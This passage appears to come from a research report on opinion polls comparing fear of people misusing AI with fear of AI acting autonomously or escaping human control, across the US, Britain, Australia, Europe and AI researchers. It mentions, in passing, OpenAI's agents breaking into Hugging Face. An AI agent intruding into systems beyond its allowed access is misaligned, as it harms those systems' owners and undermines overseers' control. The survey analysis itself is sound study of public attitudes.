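| Policy | Stated reason | Stated objection | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | None | None | 86% |
| Action by Congress on control | Losing control of AI | None | 84% |
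| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | Need to show control | None | 82% |
| Guardrails over no regulation | Bioweapons and AI evading control | None | 78% |
| Testing by companies | Bad actors weaponising AI | Slower innovation, government control | 71% |
| Security against foreign access | Protecting technology and national security | Cost, slower development | 70% |
| Liability (January, ten districts) | Bioweapons, cyberattacks, mass casualties | Lawsuits, unfair blame | 68% |
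| Export controls | Adversaries using American technology | Lost competitiveness | 64% |
| SB 1047 (joint poll, 2024) | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Harm to open-source AI, concentrated power | 62% |
| Testing by government | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks | Government influence, slower development | 59% |
| Shared international standards | Cyberattacks, bioweapons, loss of control | Foreign influence, China's advantage | 55% |
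| SB 1047 (Bold Decision, 2024) | None | Fines, companies leaving | 28% |

No question in the table gives loss of control as its only reason and also includes an objection, so the table doesn't allow a fair comparison with the misuse questions.

A pollster could fill the gap with two versions of a question about a single policy that would plausibly help with both dangers. Respondents might read that Congress is considering a bill to require independent tests of the most powerful AI systems before release. Supporters say the tests would help prevent either **people using AI** or **AI systems acting on their own**, depending on the version, from shutting down hospitals. Opponents say the tests would slow innovation. Respondents then say whether they support the bill, oppose it or are not sure.

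As with the matched questions about a power cut, each respondent should see only one randomly chosen version, before any other question about AI. The proposed law, its sponsor, the harm, the objection and the answer options would stay the same. A third version with no supporters' argument would show whether either reason increases support, since people may want the tests anyway. Half of each group could also get the question without the objection, which would show how much the objection lowers support.

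The institute's usual sample is too small to compare the versions reliably. Splitting the June survey into two halves would give a margin of error of about 8 points on the difference between them. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 2,600 people per version, assuming support around 65% and the same design effect. The total, roughly 5,300 people, is about five times the size of the June survey, which took two days. Including the version with no reason would require another 2,600.

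## Whether other countries and AI researchers show the same order

The two polls that compare the fears most directly, by Quinnipiac and CBS News, both surveyed Americans in September 2026. If misuse were the greater fear only in the United States, the result might reflect American politics or that month's news more than how people generally think about AI. No pollster elsewhere seems to have repeated Quinnipiac's forced choice, so the evidence from other countries comes from questions that only resemble it.

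### Britain

In the second half of April 2026, YouGov had an AI system interview 1,263 British adults, much as it did in the United States. Of these adults, 32% raised misuse and online harms, such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26% raised safety and catastrophic risk. The 6-point gap is larger than its margin of error, which is about 4 points at most. However, only people willing to chat with an AI took part.

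Misuse therefore came up more often than autonomous AI in Britain, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But the gap depends on YouGov's categories. Its catastrophic risk theme includes weaponisation and military use as well as loss of control, and counting the answers about weapons as misuse would widen the gap. A separate theme covers the wish to keep AI under human authority, and counting some of those answers as fear of autonomous AI would narrow it. Some people raised both dangers. One man worried that a fraudster could imitate a child's voice to alarm a parent, then mentioned loss of control.

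In an older British survey, conducted by Rethink Priorities between 31 July and 2 August 2024, 1,452 adults listed the three things they thought most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons and 37% for pandemics. All mentions of AI or robots went into one category, so the 9% can't be divided between fear of human misuse and fear of autonomous AI. Someone who feared a virus designed with AI's help might have been counted under man-made pandemics.

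The survey is more useful for checking whether Americans are unusually quick to think of AI, and they don't seem to be. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, asked similar open questions, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

### Opposite orders in Australia

*80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reports a survey of 1,141 people in January and February 2024. Australians were most concerned about a form of autonomous harm, AI systems that are unsafe, untrustworthy and misaligned with human values. Their other top worries included cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, unemployment and AI failures that damage critical infrastructure.

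The top concern was much broader than the others. A person could share it after getting bad advice from a chatbot, or because they distrust the company that made it. In a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe (Noetel, 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Infrastructure failures and cyberattacks, both among the top worries, can be compared more fairly because each is a specific event.

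Two years later, criminal misuse was one of the leading concerns, along with jobs and privacy, in Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026). The survey covered 2,010 adults from 20 to 28 January, according to Calabrese (2026), in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*. Researchers at the Australian National University had also asked about 15 threats to the country, and AI as a weapon ranked as the most serious, ahead of a severe economic crisis, as Canberra Daily reports.

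The simpler explanation is that the lists were different, though Australians may have changed their minds between 2024 and 2026. People with many different complaints can choose a broad statement about unsafe AI, while a list of national threats makes people think of enemies. This supports the view that people's answers depend on how the question is asked, at least when pollsters use long lists of unequal items.

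### Europe, Asia and surveys of many countries

Surveys that mention both dangers are rare outside the English-speaking world. Even the 2023 German survey asked directly only about loss of control. The broadest evidence comes from Public First, the firm that also polled for Politico. It surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including France, Germany, Poland, Japan, India, Indonesia and Vietnam.

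GZERO Media (2026) reports that the most common fears in a 15-country survey included losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. Fears of misuse and of losing control are evidently common well beyond the United States. But GZERO gives no percentage for either, so we can't tell from its report which was more common, and the order could differ between countries in ways an average would not show.

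Americans do not seem unusually relaxed about machines acting alone, so that probably doesn't explain why they put misuse first. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) compares 29 countries using a 2024 survey. Americans were more worried than average about driverless cars and close to average on robotic surgery. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable with both. If comfort with everyday machines carries over to larger dangers, people in those two countries might put misuse even further ahead of autonomous AI, but the survey did not ask about misuse.

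Bautista and colleagues also found that differences between countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in these attitudes. The rest is between people in the same country. That makes it likely that the American order holds in most places, but not everywhere. If a share *v* of the variation is between countries, the typical distance of a country from the average, measured in standard deviations of opinion within a country, is

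√(*v* / (1 − *v*)).

With *v* at 6%, this is about 0.25. Among Americans who chose one of Quinnipiac's two dangers, 61% chose misuse, which puts the average American about 0.28 standard deviations on the misuse side of an even split. If the average country matches the United States, and countries differ on this question as much as they do on driverless cars, more people would choose autonomous agents than misuse in about one country in seven.

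Britain is a weak test of whether the order is specific to the United States, because British opinion on AI is so similar to American opinion. The polling firm Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Social Europe reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI was already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral or didn't know whether AI was good or bad. People without a settled view of AI are probably also more easily swayed by how a question about its dangers is worded.

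### Comparisons that fail

Surveys on the same topic can produce very different figures, even within one country. Three surveys asked Australians whether the risks of AI outweigh its benefits.

| Survey | Date | Risks outweigh benefits |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Summer 2025 | 33% |
| Safe AI Campaign | January 2026 | 46% |
| Lowy Institute | 2026 | 64% |

In the YouGov survey, reported in a paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues, 25% thought the benefits were greater, so 42% chose neither side. In the Lowy Institute's poll, 34% said the benefits were greater, which leaves only 2% who chose neither. Most of the 31-point difference probably comes from whether people could avoid taking a side. Anyone who compared the Lowy figure with a British or American question that had a middle option would wrongly conclude that Australians are far more worried.

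Extinction questions have the same problem. In October 2025, Roy Morgan asked Australians by text message whether AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades, and 25% said yes. In YouGov's American polls that year, up to 43% were concerned about AI ending the human race, but those polls set no time limit, and people could say they were only somewhat concerned. In summer 2025, YouGov also asked people in nine countries to choose up to three likely causes of extinction. English and colleagues report that 13% on average chose robots or AI, one point fewer than chose the bees dying out. They infer that the public seems unlikely to see AI as an existential threat, but the question can't show that because people could choose only three causes.

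The surveys' dates matter too, because opinion has moved quickly. The share of Australians who see more risk than benefit in AI rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026 in the Lowy Institute's polls. In Britain, the government survey found 28% seeing more risks than benefits in 2023, and by June 2026 the figure was 38%, according to the ONS, the national statistics office. An Australian ranking from early 2024 and an American one from September 2026 could therefore differ even if people in the two countries had always thought alike.

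Translation can change what a question is about. The French word *contrôle* often means a check or an inspection, so a question about human *contrôle* of AI might make people think of audits rather than the ability to shut a system down. Interview methods also differ between countries. In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, the Pew Research Center interviewed people by phone in Japan and face to face in India. People may be more reluctant to admit a fear of killer robots in person than over the phone. Pew asked about general concern, but a question comparing fear of human misuse with fear of autonomous AI would have the same problem.

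### What worries AI researchers

People who work on AI are less likely than the public to get their ideas about it from films, so their answers are a different kind of check on the public's answers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers whose AI papers were posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of these researchers, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the share who started the survey, but the final analysis included only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

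One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand and gave each up to three codes. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers and existential risk in 3.4%. One researcher feared what armed forces, criminals and greedy companies would do with "stupid" AI, but did not fear a rogue superintelligent machine.

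The researchers define "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, which covers carelessness as well as crime, though their example of a powerful tool in the wrong hands sounds more like crime. Karanam, the main coder, explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described a specific case, so their answers left it unclear who would cause the harm and whether it would be deliberate. The result depends on how one groups the codes, as it did with the American public's open answers.

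| Counted as misuse | Counted as autonomous harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Existential risk | 10.6% to 3.4% |
| Malicious use | Existential risk, alignment and control | 10.6% to 7.4% |
| Malicious use, misuse | Existential risk, alignment and control | 20.5% to 7.4% |
| Malicious use | Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment, lack of human oversight | 10.6% to 13.9% |

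The combined figures are upper limits, because one answer could be counted under several codes. Autonomous harm leads only in the last row, which counts vague answers about safety or advanced AI in general as fear of machines acting alone. Misuse leads in the three narrower comparisons, so the researchers' answers mostly agree with the American polls.

### Why researchers can't stand in for the public

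AI researchers differ from the general public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 71% had a doctorate and 81% were men. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits were at least as great as its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in 2023. They came from 92 countries, but the survey was only in English. Those who replied to the emails may also have had stronger opinions than those who didn't.

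The two groups were closer on specific harms. When researchers and the British public chose from a list of negative effects, both put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime in the top three. But the American experts Pew surveyed were less worried than the public about impersonation.

Researchers' beliefs about the future also affect which danger they mention. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI as capable as people across most tasks, is inevitable. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the rest. A sample with more researchers who held this belief would therefore have shown more fear of autonomous AI.

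### Why their answers don't measure the danger

Researchers, like the public, may not worry most about the danger they think is most likely or most harmful. A researcher might put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% and still name fraud as their biggest worry, because fraud is happening now.

Earlier surveys suggest that something like this happens. Noetel and colleagues cite three large surveys in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance that superhuman AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the most recent of these because it asked researchers for forecasts and left little room for uncertainty or for other ways of thinking about risk. Their objection is reasonable, since there are no past extinctions from AI to check such forecasts against. But asking researchers how worried they are instead doesn't produce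 a better estimate. Karanam, too, writes that the answers were valuable for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not for their predictive power.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey about American national security, also found that people may expect a danger they don't rank as the top threat. Respondents chose adversaries' misuse of AI most often, with 72% putting it among their top three threats. Yet 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way for people to regain it.
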